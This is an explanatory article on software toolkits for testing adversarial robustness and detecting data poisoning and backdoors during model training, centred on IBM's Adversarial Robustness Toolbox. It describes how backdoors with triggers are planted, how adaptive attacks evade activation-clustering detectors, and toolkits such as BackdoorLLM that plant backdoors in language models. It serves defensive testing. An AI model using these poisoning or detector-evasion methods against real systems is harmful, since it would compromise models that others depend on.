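# Software tools for testing adversarial robustness and detecting data poisoning during model training

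## What can go wrong while a model is trained, and what do these tools look for?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how machine-learning models learn from data, and of defences against them. Some attacks target a finished model, while others happen during data collection or training and leave a fault that lasts after release. Researchers have packaged many of these attacks, and tests for them, as free software such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source Python library. Developers can use these tools to attack a model during training, search the training data for planted examples and inspect saved copies of the model for hidden behaviour.

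A classifier that recognises road signs is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights or parameters. The developer collects photographs of signs and attaches the correct label to each. A training program runs the photographs through the function, computes a loss (a number for how far the predictions lie from the labels), shifts the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the goal as finding the weights Θ* that minimise the total loss over all N examples:

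Θ* = arg min Σ L(F(xᵢ; Θ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its label, F is the network and L is the loss. Planted examples enter the sum in the same way as clean ones, and both change the weights. During training, the program saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. At the end, the developer measures accuracy on validation images held back from training.

### Where an attacker can act

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists what an attacker might control. An attacker might control part of the data, the labels, the code or the model's parameters during training, and the inputs after deployment. The road-sign classifier shows how the resulting attacks differ.

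An evasion attack targets a trained model without tampering with its training. The attacker makes an adversarial example, an input deliberately changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) reports that black and white stickers on a real stop sign made a research classifier give the attackers' chosen wrong label in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. An attack's success rate against a model can be very different from its success rate against a product that contains the model. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tried published attacks for hiding signs on four commercial car models, and 28 of 30 test combinations had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6%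 in the original papers. One likely reason is that the cars store a detected sign until they have passed it, so a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the sign could be detected.

Data poisoning means adding or changing training examples to change what a model learns. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that developers often gather data from unverified sources, in amounts too large for anyone to inspect every sample. If the model classifies road signs, for example, the crudest attack mislabels many signs and lowers accuracy overall. Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify only a few chosen inputs, such as one particular sign at one junction.

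A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. Gu and colleagues pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto training images of stop signs and labelled those images as speed limits. The yellow square is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target class. The trained network still recognised most ordinary stop signs, but it classified most stop signs with the square as speed limits. They then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A backdoor attacker can choose any pattern and have the network trained to respond to it, rather than having to search, as an evasion attacker does, for a pattern that happens to fool a network without a backdoor.

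Anyone checking labels by eye could have caught those planted images, since a stop sign labelled "speed limit" is clearly wrong. In clean-label poisoning, every planted example keeps its correct label, so checking labels doesn't reveal the attack. In *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019), the attacker added a faint wave pattern to training images without changing their labels. When the target class was "speed limit 50", the trained network assigned several other kinds of sign to that class if they carried the pattern. Other speed-limit signs were the easiest to attack. According to Vassilev and colleagues, clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples, but the attacker doesn't need to control the labelling.

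Attackers can also target the training code. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack on dropout, a routine step that switches off random parts of the network during training. The attacker manipulates the randomness to lower performance on chosen classes. Searching the training images would not reveal the attack, because the images are clean.

Weight tampering changes a model's parameters rather than its training data, either directly or through malicious updates. Malicious updates are possible in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model and send their updates to a central server. A more unusual method is Rowhammer, which exploits electrical disturbance in memory chips to flip stored bits. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) report in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* that flipping one bit in a full-precision model is enough to create a backdoor. Their slides illustrate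 the attack with speed limit signs from 20 to 120 km/h, all classified as stop signs once they carry the trigger. However, *ROBBIN* (2026) notes that a backdoor that works on one device may fail on another because memory chips differ in which bits will flip.

### Notation and the two basic rates

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, set out the usual notation. A clean example is a pair (x, y), an input and its label. The attacker has a trigger t and a trigger function φ that puts the trigger into the input:

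- with a changed label, the poisoned example is (φ(x, t), ŷ), where ŷ is the attacker's chosen label, usually the target class;
- in clean-label poisoning it is (φ(x, t), y), with the label untouched.

The function φ may paste the same patch on every image or vary the trigger from image to image. This matters for detection because some tests assume a fixed pattern.

The poisoning rate is the fraction of training examples that are poisoned. The US road-sign set that Gu and colleagues used has 8,612 images, so a rate of 1% would mean 86 poisoned images. Rates of 1% and 5% are the most common in the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned examples have to come from the target class, so the rate can't exceed that class's share of the training set. In CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small pictures in 100 classes, poisoning every image of one class gives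 a rate of only 1%.

Attack success rate is the fraction of triggered inputs on which the backdoor does what the attacker wanted. Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary inputs. Robust accuracy, the corresponding measure for evasion, is accuracy on inputs that a stated attack has perturbed within a stated limit.

Attack success rates from different papers are not always comparable. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) reports a backdoored road-sign network with 85% clean accuracy and a 99.2% attack success rate, but the attack only had to produce a wrong answer, not a particular one. The paper therefore defines the rate as the relative loss of accuracy, 1 − (accuracy on triggered inputs ÷ accuracy on clean inputs), rather than the share of triggered inputs assigned to a chosen class.

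### Why an ordinary accuracy test misses a backdoor

Gu and colleagues compared an honestly trained road-sign network with one carrying the yellow-square backdoor. All figures are percentages.

| Test images | Honest network | Backdoored network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean stop signs, correct | 89.7 | 87.8 |
| Clean speed-limit signs, correct | 88.3 | 82.9 |
| Clean warning signs, correct | 91.0 | 93.3 |
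| All clean signs, correct | 90.0 | 89.3 |
| Stop signs with yellow square, classified as speed limits | not reported | 90.3 |

Overall clean accuracy fell by 0.7 points. A customer who had asked for 89% would have accepted the network.

If a share q of the test images carries a backdoor's trigger, measured accuracy is (1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × accuracy on triggered images. In a clean validation set q is zero, so measured accuracy is the same whether the attack success rate is 0% or 100%. Even if one test image in a thousand carried the trigger, the backdoor could lower measured accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Attackers therefore choose triggers that are rare in normal use.

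Checking accuracy class by class helps a little. Accuracy on speed-limit signs dropped by 5.4 percentage points with the yellow square as the trigger and by 12 points with a picture of a bomb, which might have made a tester suspicious if they had a network without the backdoor for comparison. But most buyers of a model have no clean version to compare it with, and a picture of a flower worked as a trigger while overall accuracy rose slightly. When the same researchers put backdoors into a classifier of handwritten digits, the error on clean images never rose by more than 0.17 points.

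Vassilev and colleagues say that ordinary performance metrics usually reveal poisoning that damages the whole model, because the drop in performance is large.

Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in one of the backdoored network's later layers that were active only when the trigger was in the image. The backdoor's effect also persisted after some retraining. When they adapted a backdoored network from US to Swedish traffic signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. Tools that detect backdoors look for evidence like this and for irregularities in the training data, because validation accuracy does not reveal a backdoor.

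### Who knows what, and when to test

A threat model describes what the attacker and the defender each know and can change. Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by how much they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. Testers make this strong assumption to see the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send inputs and read the outputs. A grey-box attacker's knowledge falls in between. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence in use.

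Abad and colleagues grade both attackers and defenders as black-box, grey-box or white-box, based on their access as well as their knowledge. A black-box attacker might put stickers on stop signs in the street and hope that someone photographs them for a training set. A grey-box attacker might be able to add images to part of the data without controlling the training. A white-box attacker could build a backdoor into their own model and publish it for others to download. A defending company that rents a model through an online service can only query it, so it cannot run tests that need the weights or the training data. Many defences also assume that the defender has a set of trusted clean examples.

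What a defender can reach decides when a test can run. Abad and colleagues sort defences by three moments:

- Pre-training tests examine the data before any learning starts, when the remedy is cheap: remove the suspect examples.
- In-training tests need control of the training run. They watch or change the learning itself.
- Post-training tests take a finished model, look for a hidden trigger or abnormal weights, and sometimes try to repair it.

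Nearly 60% of the defences they reviewed are post-training and 33% in-training. Purely pre-training methods are rare, below 5%. The lopsidedness is awkward, since a post-training defence assumes that the attack has already worked. It is also understandable, because many people who use a model never see its training data. (In work on language models "pre-training" has another meaning, the first and largest stage of training itself.)

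Evasion attacks happen only after a model is released, but resistance to them depends largely on the weights set during training. One of the main defenses, adversarial training, repeatedly generates adversarial examples against the current model, gives them their correct labels and trains the model on them. According to Vassilev and colleagues, using a stronger attack in this process makes the model more resistant but requires more computation and usually reduces accuracy on clean data. A developer who measures robust accuracy at successive checkpoints can see whether the training is helping and change course, while one who finds out after release usually has to train the model again. Adversarial examples are also hard to filter out before they reach the model. Carlini and Wagner, whose work the taxonomy recounts, got past ten methods for detecting them.

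### Counting a detector's errors

A detector of poisoned examples makes two kinds of mistake. It can miss a poisoned item or flag a clean one. Take an invented set of 10,000 road-sign images with a poisoning rate of 1%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean images | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All images | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The true-positive rate is the share of poisoned items that the detector flags, here 80 ÷ 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean items that it flags by mistake, here 495 ÷ 9,900, or 5%. Even with these rates, 495 of the 575 flagged images (86%) are clean, because the set contains far more clean images than poisoned ones. Deleting everything flagged would still leave 20 poisoned images in the set. If 5% of the images were poisoned and both rates stayed the same, a little under half of the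 flagged images would be poisoned. The same calculation applies to a detector that classifies whole models instead of images.

Most detectors give each item a suspicion score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which items are flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more poisoned items but also flags more clean ones. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold, summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the chance that a random poisoned item scores higher than a random clean one. If two poisoned images score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the poisoned image scores higher in five of the six possible poisoned-clean pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

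AUROC does not depend on the poisoning rate, so it is useful for comparing detectors but poorly suited to planning a clean-up. A detector that simply flags or passes each image, with the counts in the table above, has an AUROC of 0.875 but still discards six clean images for every poisoned one. All three measures also require knowing which items are poisoned. Testers know this in an experiment because they planted the poisoned items, but nobody knows it for a data set collected from the web.

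## Which attacks and defences do the toolkits contain?

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), started by a team at IBM, covers both evasion and data poisoning, while most other free toolkits specialise in one or the other. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* also lists extraction (copying a model by sending it queries) and inference (using a model to learn about its private training data) as part of the toolkit's scope.

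ART began mainly as a library for evasion. Version 0.3.0 added defences against poisoning, according to IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0*. Version 1.0 extended the library from deep networks and images to older kinds of model and tabular data. In July 2020, IBM moved the project to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open-source software. The foundation's AI branch lists it as a "graduate" project, its highest maturity level. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, funded part of the work, according to *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.20*, the project's page on PyPI, the main index of Python packages.

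### One wrapper for many frameworks

Developers build and train models in a framework, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, and each framework has its own commands. ART wraps each model in an estimator, which gives every model the same set of commands, so attacks don't have to be rewritten for each framework.

Suppose a developer has trained the road-sign classifier in PyTorch. They put the network inside ART's PyTorch wrapper and state the shape of an input image, the number of classes and the range of valid pixel values, usually 0 to 255 or 0 to 1. If the network expects normalised images, they also give the number to subtract from each pixel and the number to divide by. ART's *art.estimators* page sets out the main commands that attacks and defences can then use:

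- `predict(x)` returns the model's outputs for the inputs x.
- `fit(x, y)` trains the model on inputs x with labels y.
- `loss_gradient(x, y)` returns ∇ₓL(x, y), which measures how the loss L changes as each value in the input changes.
- `get_activations(x, layer)` returns the outputs of a chosen layer inside a neural network.

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower the loss. A typical white-box evasion attack instead keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to adjust them and raise the loss. The attack code calls `loss_gradient`, and the wrapper computes the gradient in PyTorch. If the developer later rebuilds the classifier in TensorFlow, they change the wrapper and keep the attack code.

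The commands a model supports limit which tests can run on it. A black-box attack needs only `predict`, so *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) includes a wrapper for any Python function that returns predictions. That function could send images to an online service whose weights the tester never sees. White-box attacks and ART's adversarial trainers also need a loss gradient. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, has no useful gradient because its output changes in jumps rather than smoothly. ART can therefore wrap a random forest but cannot run every attack on it.

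The wrapper can also introduce errors. According to ART's documentation, the wrapper infers the names and order of a network's layers and may get them wrong, which matters for any detector that examines a particular layer. A worse fault affected the wrapper for PyTorch object detectors, which are models that locate and name objects in an image. According to NewReleases' *ART 1.19.2*, a copy of the project's release notes, every calculation of losses or gradients altered some of the model's internal settings. The gradients were inaccurate, and the model gradually changed during testing. Version 1.19.2 fixed the fault. Developers can check for similar faults by comparing the model's saved values before and after a test.

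### What ART's modules contain

The hosted documentation of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox lists 56 entries for evasion attacks. Several entries are versions of the same attack for different frameworks, and merging those leaves 47 attacks. Most alter images, either by changing many pixels slightly or by adding a visible patch. A few target speech recognition, video, tabular data or malware detectors.

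ART's *art.attacks.poisoning* page lists 11 Python classes for poisoning attacks. One reproduces the backdoor attack of Gu and colleagues, and several others are clean-label attacks. Two put backdoors into models that generate images, and one targets support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. The attacks let developers poison their own data and test whether a defence detects it.

Four detectors search a training set for poison, and they need different information. ART's *art.defences.detector.poison* page gives the requirements:

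- Activation clustering groups the training examples by the activity they cause inside the network. It needs the trained network and the training data.
- Spectral signatures looks for examples whose internal activity is unusual in a particular statistical sense. It needs the same access, plus an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned.
- The provenance defence needs to know where each example came from, such as which camera took each photograph. It then looks for sources whose data make the model perform worse.
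- Reject on negative impact (RONI) measures whether suspect data lower the model's performance on a separate validation set. Since a backdoor barely affects clean accuracy, this is better suited to poisoning that damages the whole model.

Trainers change how the model learns. ART's documentation lists nine, not counting the templates that other trainers build on, and six of them work only in PyTorch. Most of the nine are forms of adversarial training. In the basic version, described on ART's *art.defences.trainer* page, the developer chooses one or more attacks and the share of each training batch to replace with adversarial versions, which is half by default.

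Preprocessors alter data before it reaches the model. JPEG compression, for example, may remove some of the fine detail that an adversarial example depends on, and MP3 compression may do the same for audio. Others change the training examples, for instance by blending pairs of images and their labels.

In ART, a "transformer" is a defence that takes a model and returns a modified one, which is unrelated to the transformer architecture behind large language models. ART's *art.defences.transformer.poisoning* page lists two such defences against backdoors. Neural Cleanse searches a trained classifier for a trigger and can try to remove the backdoor. STRIP checks inputs for triggers while the model is in use.

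ART also has three families of tools for certifying robustness to evasion. An attack can show that a model fails on some altered input, but if the attack fails, a stronger one might still succeed. Certification instead tries to establish a limit within which no change to the input can alter the prediction. Two of the families track the whole range of values that an input could take as it passes through the network. The third, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the input and combines the predictions.

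### Why published counts differ

For version 1.0.0 of the toolbox, Nicolae and colleagues describe 18 evasion attacks and one method for finding poisoned training data. An older Linux Foundation page gives 39 attack modules and 29 defence modules for the whole toolbox. These figures can't be compared with the 56 entries in the current documentation, which cover only evasion attacks and include duplicates of the same attack for different frameworks.

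The documentation doesn't match the latest code either. It still lists wrappers for MXNet and the first version of TensorFlow, but version 1.20.0 removed both, along with attacks and tools that worked only in those frameworks, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*. It also omits two evasion attacks that NewReleases' *ART 1.19.0* lists as new in version 1.19.0. The page on poisoning omits attacks on object detectors, which Safety, a service that tracks Python packages, dates to version 1.14.0. For a purchase or an audit, an exact count is best taken from the installed package and recorded with the version number.

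### How current is ART?

As of 20 June 2026, the latest release of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) was version 1.20.1, from 7 July 2025, according to *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* on the download tracker pepy.tech. OpenTrain, a site that checks research code, found in June 2026 that developers had last updated the repository on 12 December 2025. People still use the toolbox, and pepy.tech counted 27,716 downloads in 30 days, although that figure includes automated software builds. More than a third of downloads over the latest quarter were of versions older than 1.20.1, so two teams reporting "tested with ART" may have run different code.

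The gap between releases matters because of a security flaw in the component that connects ART to Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning jobs. NVD's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, covers every version up to 1.20.1. The component loads model files without a safety setting that would restrict them to weights, so a malicious file can run an attacker's code on the tester's computer. This is a particular problem because people often use ART on models they don't trust. The database published the entry in May 2026, and no newer release had appeared by 20 June. Teams that use this component should accept model files only from sources they control, or run the test on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or private data.

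### How the other toolkits compare

Foolbox, CleverHans and Torchattacks are libraries of evasion attacks, mostly for image classifiers. All three suit a developer who wants to measure robust accuracy and doesn't need poisoning tests. Foolbox works with PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, while Torchattacks works only with PyTorch. SecML-Torch, a newer evasion library for PyTorch, can also run Foolbox's attacks as an add-on.

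Attacks on text have to replace, add or remove words or characters while keeping the meaning, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel's brightness can. TextAttack provides such attacks and also supports adversarial training. Its *Training API Reference* describes a trainer modelled on the one in Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used library for language models. Developers can replace individual parts of the trainer, such as the training step or the loss.

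The backdoor toolkits let researchers plant a backdoor and then try to find or remove it. BackdoorBench and TrojanZoo focus on image classifiers, and OpenBackdoor focuses on text. BackdoorMBTI covers images, text and audio. BackdoorLLM is for language models that generate text, and its attacks include poisoning the training data, editing the weights and changing the model's internal activity while it runs.

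| Tool | Data types | Attack families | Defence families | Support for language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Images, tables, audio, video | Evasion, poisoning, extraction, inference | Adversarial training, preprocessing, detection, model repair, certification | Little; no wrapper for text generation |
| Foolbox | Mainly images | Evasion | None | No |
| CleverHans | Mainly images | Evasion | Adversarial training | No |
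| Torchattacks | Images | Evasion | None | No |
| TextAttack | Text | Evasion | Adversarial training, added training examples | Yes, mainly text classifiers |
| TrojanZoo | Images | Backdoors | Data filtering, model inspection, model repair | No |
| BackdoorBench | Images | Backdoors | Data filtering, safer training, model repair | No |
| OpenBackdoor | Text | Backdoors | Data and input filtering | Yes, mainly text classifiers |
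| BackdoorMBTI | Images, text, audio | Backdoors | Detection, model repair | Yes, text classifiers |
| BackdoorLLM | Text | Backdoors from data, weights or internal activity | Model repair | Yes, text generation |

The latest release dates of the toolkits other than ART are unconfirmed. Developers should check them before choosing a toolkit, because one that hasn't been updated to match its framework may not run on a current model, or may need an old version of the framework with known faults.

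### Where coverage is thin

Image classifiers have the most tools, especially for evasion attacks. Someone testing the road-sign classifier could choose among dozens of attacks in ART alone, then repeat the main ones in Foolbox or Torchattacks to check that a result doesn't depend on one library's code.

The toolkits contain far fewer tests for language-model training. ART's four poison detectors are all designed for training sets with inputs and labels, and activation clustering examines the data one class at a time. A road-sign classifier might have 43 classes, but a language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, usually from tens of thousands of possibilities, so there is no small set of classes to examine. OpenBackdoor and BackdoorMBTI handle text, but chiefly for models that sort it into categories, such as positive and negative reviews.

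ART's main list of estimators has wrappers for classification, regression, object detection and tracking, speech recognition and generation, but none for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to choose a series of actions by trial and error from rewards. ART's poison detectors would be hard to adapt to reinforcement learning because they examine a fixed set of examples, while the model's own actions produce much of the data during training. An attacker might also change the rewards instead of any label.

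ART has no module for checking whether someone has changed a model's weights directly. If an attacker flips a bit in memory, as in the Rowhammer attack, the training data stay clean, so ART's four poison detectors have nothing to find. Neural Cleanse might detect the resulting backdoor, because it examines the finished model. ART's "adversarial weight perturbation" trainer deliberately disturbs the weights during training to make the model more robust and, despite its name, does not detect tampering. BackdoorLLM includes attacks that edit weights, but it is designed to compare backdoors and defences, not to check that a file matches an approved copy.

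### Having a method and having a working test

A toolkit's feature list shows which methods it implements, but whether a method works on a particular model depends on factors such as the settings, framework and version.

The settings can matter a great deal. One of ART's adversarial trainers allows each pixel to change by up to 8 by default. That default is for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images with pixel values from 0 to 255, so the limit is about 3% of the range. If a developer uses images with values from 0 to 1 and keeps the default, the attack can turn any pixel fully black or fully white, and the network would then train on images in which the road sign may no longer be visible.

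The spectral-signature detector has a similar problem. Its default estimate of the share of poisoned data is 33%, far above the usual experimental rates of 1% or 5%. Even if an attacker poisoned 1% of the data and put all of it into one of ten equally large classes, it would make up only about a tenth of that class. A developer has to choose a more realistic estimate, usually without knowing whether any of the data is poisoned.

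Two toolkits can also implement the same method differently. ART's activation clustering can identify the poisoned group of examples either by choosing the smaller group or by comparing the distances between groups. TrojanZoo's version has four rules, according to developer ain-soph's documentation. One of the extra rules flags a small group only if the examples separate clearly into groups. The choice of rule matters most when the data are clean, because a rule that always picks the smaller of two unequal groups will flag clean examples. Readers of a report that activation clustering found poisoned data therefore need to know which rule was used.

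Support for a framework can also be partial. ART's documentation lists Neural Cleanse's output as a Keras model, and Keras is closely tied to TensorFlow. This suggests that PyTorch users must convert their classifier or find another implementation to use the method. Older versions may also contain errors. According to Safety, version 1.17.0 fixed a bug in both the activation-clustering and spectral-signature detectors.

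ART's documentation describes adversarial training as a promising approach whose effectiveness developers must assess "case by case". For activation clustering, it links to research by Tan and Shokri on the method's limitations, and ART includes the attack from that research. The attack trains a network to produce similar internal activations for poisoned and clean examples, which removes the difference that activation clustering relies on. Developers can therefore test the detector against an adaptive attack as well as the simpler backdoors it was designed to find.

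To check a detector on their own model, developers can plant poison in a copy of the training data, keep a list of the planted examples, train a model on the copy and run the detector. ART's detectors each have an `evaluate_defence` command that compares the results with such a list and counts the hits, misses and false alarms. It's also sensible to run the detector on a model trained without planted poison, to see how many examples it flags when there should be nothing to find. The results may not hold for other triggers, poisoning rates or models. For example, a detector that works when 1% of road signs carry a yellow square may miss a fainter trigger, or the same square on 0.1% of signs.

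## How do the tools test and improve robustness to adversarial inputs during training?

Developers can attack each checkpoint to see how easily small changes to an input fool the model so far. The attack begins with an input x that the model classifies correctly and searches for the most damaging change within a stated limit. If δ is the change and ε (epsilon) is the limit, the attack tries to find

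max L(F(x + δ; Θ), y) over every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The weights Θ stay fixed. The symbol ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and testers choose among several measures of size, called norms:

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value in the input.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary straight-line distance between the old input and the new one.
- ℓ1 is the sum of all the changes, ignoring their signs.
- ℓ0 is the number of values that change at all.

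Most published tests use ℓ∞. With colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, the usual limit is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

No practical attack is certain to find the true maximum for a deep network, so robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper limit on the network's actual robust accuracy. Adding a stronger attack can lower the measured accuracy but cannot raise it.

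### The fast gradient method and PGD

The fast gradient method uses a single gradient:

1. Compute the loss gradient, ∇ₓL, for the input.
2. Keep only the sign of each entry, plus or minus.
3. Move every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip any pixel that has left the valid range.

In symbols, x′ = clip(x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))).

Suppose a simple classifier scores a three-value input as 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.3 and answers "stop sign" when the score is above zero. The input (0.3, 0.1, 0.4) scores 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.4. To reduce the score, an attacker lowers x₁ and x₃, which have positive weights, and raises x₂, which has a negative weight. Moving each value by ε reduces the score by (2 + 1 + 0.5)ε = 3.5ε, so the answer changes once ε exceeds 0.4 ÷ 3.5, or about 0.114. With ε = 0.12, the input becomes (0.18, 0.22, 0.28) and the score is −0.02.

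The threshold depends on the norm, so a report that gives ε without the norm is incomplete. For the same input, the threshold is about 0.175 in ℓ2, and 0.2 in ℓ1, where the attacker does best by changing only x₁.

Images are easier to attack than this example suggests because small effects add up across many pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If each had a weight of only 0.01, a change of 8/255 to every value could move the score by about 0.96.

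For a linear score, one step finds the worst case exactly. A deep network's gradient changes from point to point, so the best direction at the start may be a poor one further along. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

1. Start at x, or at a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move each pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
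4. If the total change now exceeds ε, project it back to the nearest permitted change, then clip to the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken k steps.

Nicolae and colleagues give the projection for the two most common norms. For ℓ∞, it limits each value's change to at most ε. For ℓ2, it scales the whole change down to length ε if it is longer than that.

With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.12, PGD lowers the score in the example from 0.4 to 0.225, then to 0.05. A third full step would bring the total change in each value to 0.15, so the projection cuts it back to 0.12 and the score ends at −0.02. The fast gradient method gave the same score, but on a deep network PGD usually finds more adversarial examples.

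### What AutoAttack adds

PGD's results depend on the step size, the number of steps and the loss, and a bad choice can make a weak model look robust. AutoAttack removes most of these choices by running a fixed set of four attacks, one after another:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers.
- APGD-DLR works in the same way but uses a loss based on ratios between the class scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant, which can shrink the cross-entropy gradient almost to zero, doesn't affect it.
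- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of models trained to resist adversarial examples. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly and all four of AutoAttack's attacks fail.

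This takes a lot of computation. In tests with an ℓ2 limit, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, counted up to 7,566 forward and backward passes through the model. (A forward pass computes the model's output, and a backward pass computes the gradient.) Testing fewer images saves time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images and got accuracies about 0.5% higher than on the leaderboard. An error that small hardly matters for checking whether training is working, but it could change a model's rank.

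### Training on the attacks

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training problem:

min over Θ of Σ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; Θ), yᵢ) ]

The inner part of adversarial training finds a damaging change for each training example, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed examples. The program runs a new attack for every batch because adversarial examples made for the old weights may no longer work.

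The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox includes four well-known variants:

- The Madry PGD trainer uses PGD for the inner part and trains on the results.
- TRADES adds two losses together. One measures mistakes on clean images, and the other measures how far the model's output moves when an attack changes the image. A weight on the second loss lets the developer give up more clean accuracy for more robustness.
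- Adversarial weight perturbation makes a small, damaging change to the weights as well as the images and then computes the update. This favours weights that still work after a slight disturbance, which tends to help the model resist attacks on images it hasn't seen before.
- "Fast is Better than Free" starts from a random point near the image and takes a single gradient step, which makes it much cheaper than PGD.

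RobustBench lists models from the original research behind each method. The figures below are percentages for CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 or very close to it.

| Method | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry PGD | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | WideResNet-34-10 | 85.36 | 56.17 |
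| Fast single-step | PreActResNet-18 | 83.34 | 43.21 |
| Ordinary training | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78 | 0.00 |

The first three models share a network design, but their training schedules differ, so the method may not explain the whole gap. The single-step model uses a smaller network than the Madry model but comes within a point of it. None of these models came from ART's code, so a developer who uses ART's trainers may get different results.

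### The cost, and a failure to watch for

An ordinary training step needs one forward and one backward pass. PGD with k steps adds about k more of each, so training takes roughly k + 1 times as much computation (twice as much for one step, eleven times for ten). ART's basic trainer attacks only half of each batch by default, which reduces the multiple to about 1 + k/2.

Developers keep the number of attack steps (k) small on large data sets. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes four ImageNet classifiers trained with three-step projected gradient descent (PGD). Three of them trained for 300 epochs, or passes through the training data, which took about as much computation as 1,200 epochs of ordinary training.

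Single-step adversarial training can fail suddenly through catastrophic overfitting, in which the model learns to resist the one-step attack used in training but loses its resistance to attacks with more steps. The loss surface around each image becomes so curved that a single large step misses changes that would still fool the model. Accuracy against the training attack stays high or even rises, so the failure may not be visible in the training log.

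*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares single-step and ten-step training on CIFAR-100 at four perturbation sizes. At the three smaller sizes, single-step training came within about a percentage point of ten-step training's robust accuracy under AutoAttack. At the largest, single-step training collapsed to 0.00%, while ten-step training reached 4.13%, which is still too low to be much use. The paper also proposes a single-step method designed to prevent this collapse, which reached 3.46% at the largest size.

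A developer can catch this between epochs by attacking a set of held-out validation images with both the fast gradient method and PGD of ten or more steps, then comparing the model's accuracy under each. If accuracy holds steady under the fast gradient method but falls towards zero under PGD, the developer can return to the last good checkpoint and continue training with more attack steps or a smaller ε.

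The check takes fairly little compute. Attacking 500 images with 20-step PGD takes about 10,000 per-image forward and backward passes, while an epoch of single-step training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes about 100,000. A sample of 500 has a margin of error of around four percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a collapse in robustness but too coarse to choose between two similar models.

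### What a certificate promises

Certification replaces the search for a damaging change with a proof, for one input at a time, that none exists within the limit.

Interval bound propagation replaces each input value with the range it could take. In the three-value example with ε = 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.2 and 0.4, x₂ between 0 and 0.2, and x₃ between 0.3 and 0.5. The lowest possible score is 2(0.2) − 0.2 + 0.5(0.3) − 0.3 = 0.05. That is above zero, which shows without running an attack that the answer is "stop sign" for every permitted change.

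As the program passes such ranges through the layers of a deep network, they grow too wide. Suppose a network copies x₁ into two neurons and later subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, this extra width can make the final range useless even if the network is robust.

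Certified training therefore adjusts the weights to keep the ranges narrow. It lowers the worst loss that the ranges allow, instead of the loss on examples found by an attack. ART has two such trainers, one of which uses interval bounds.

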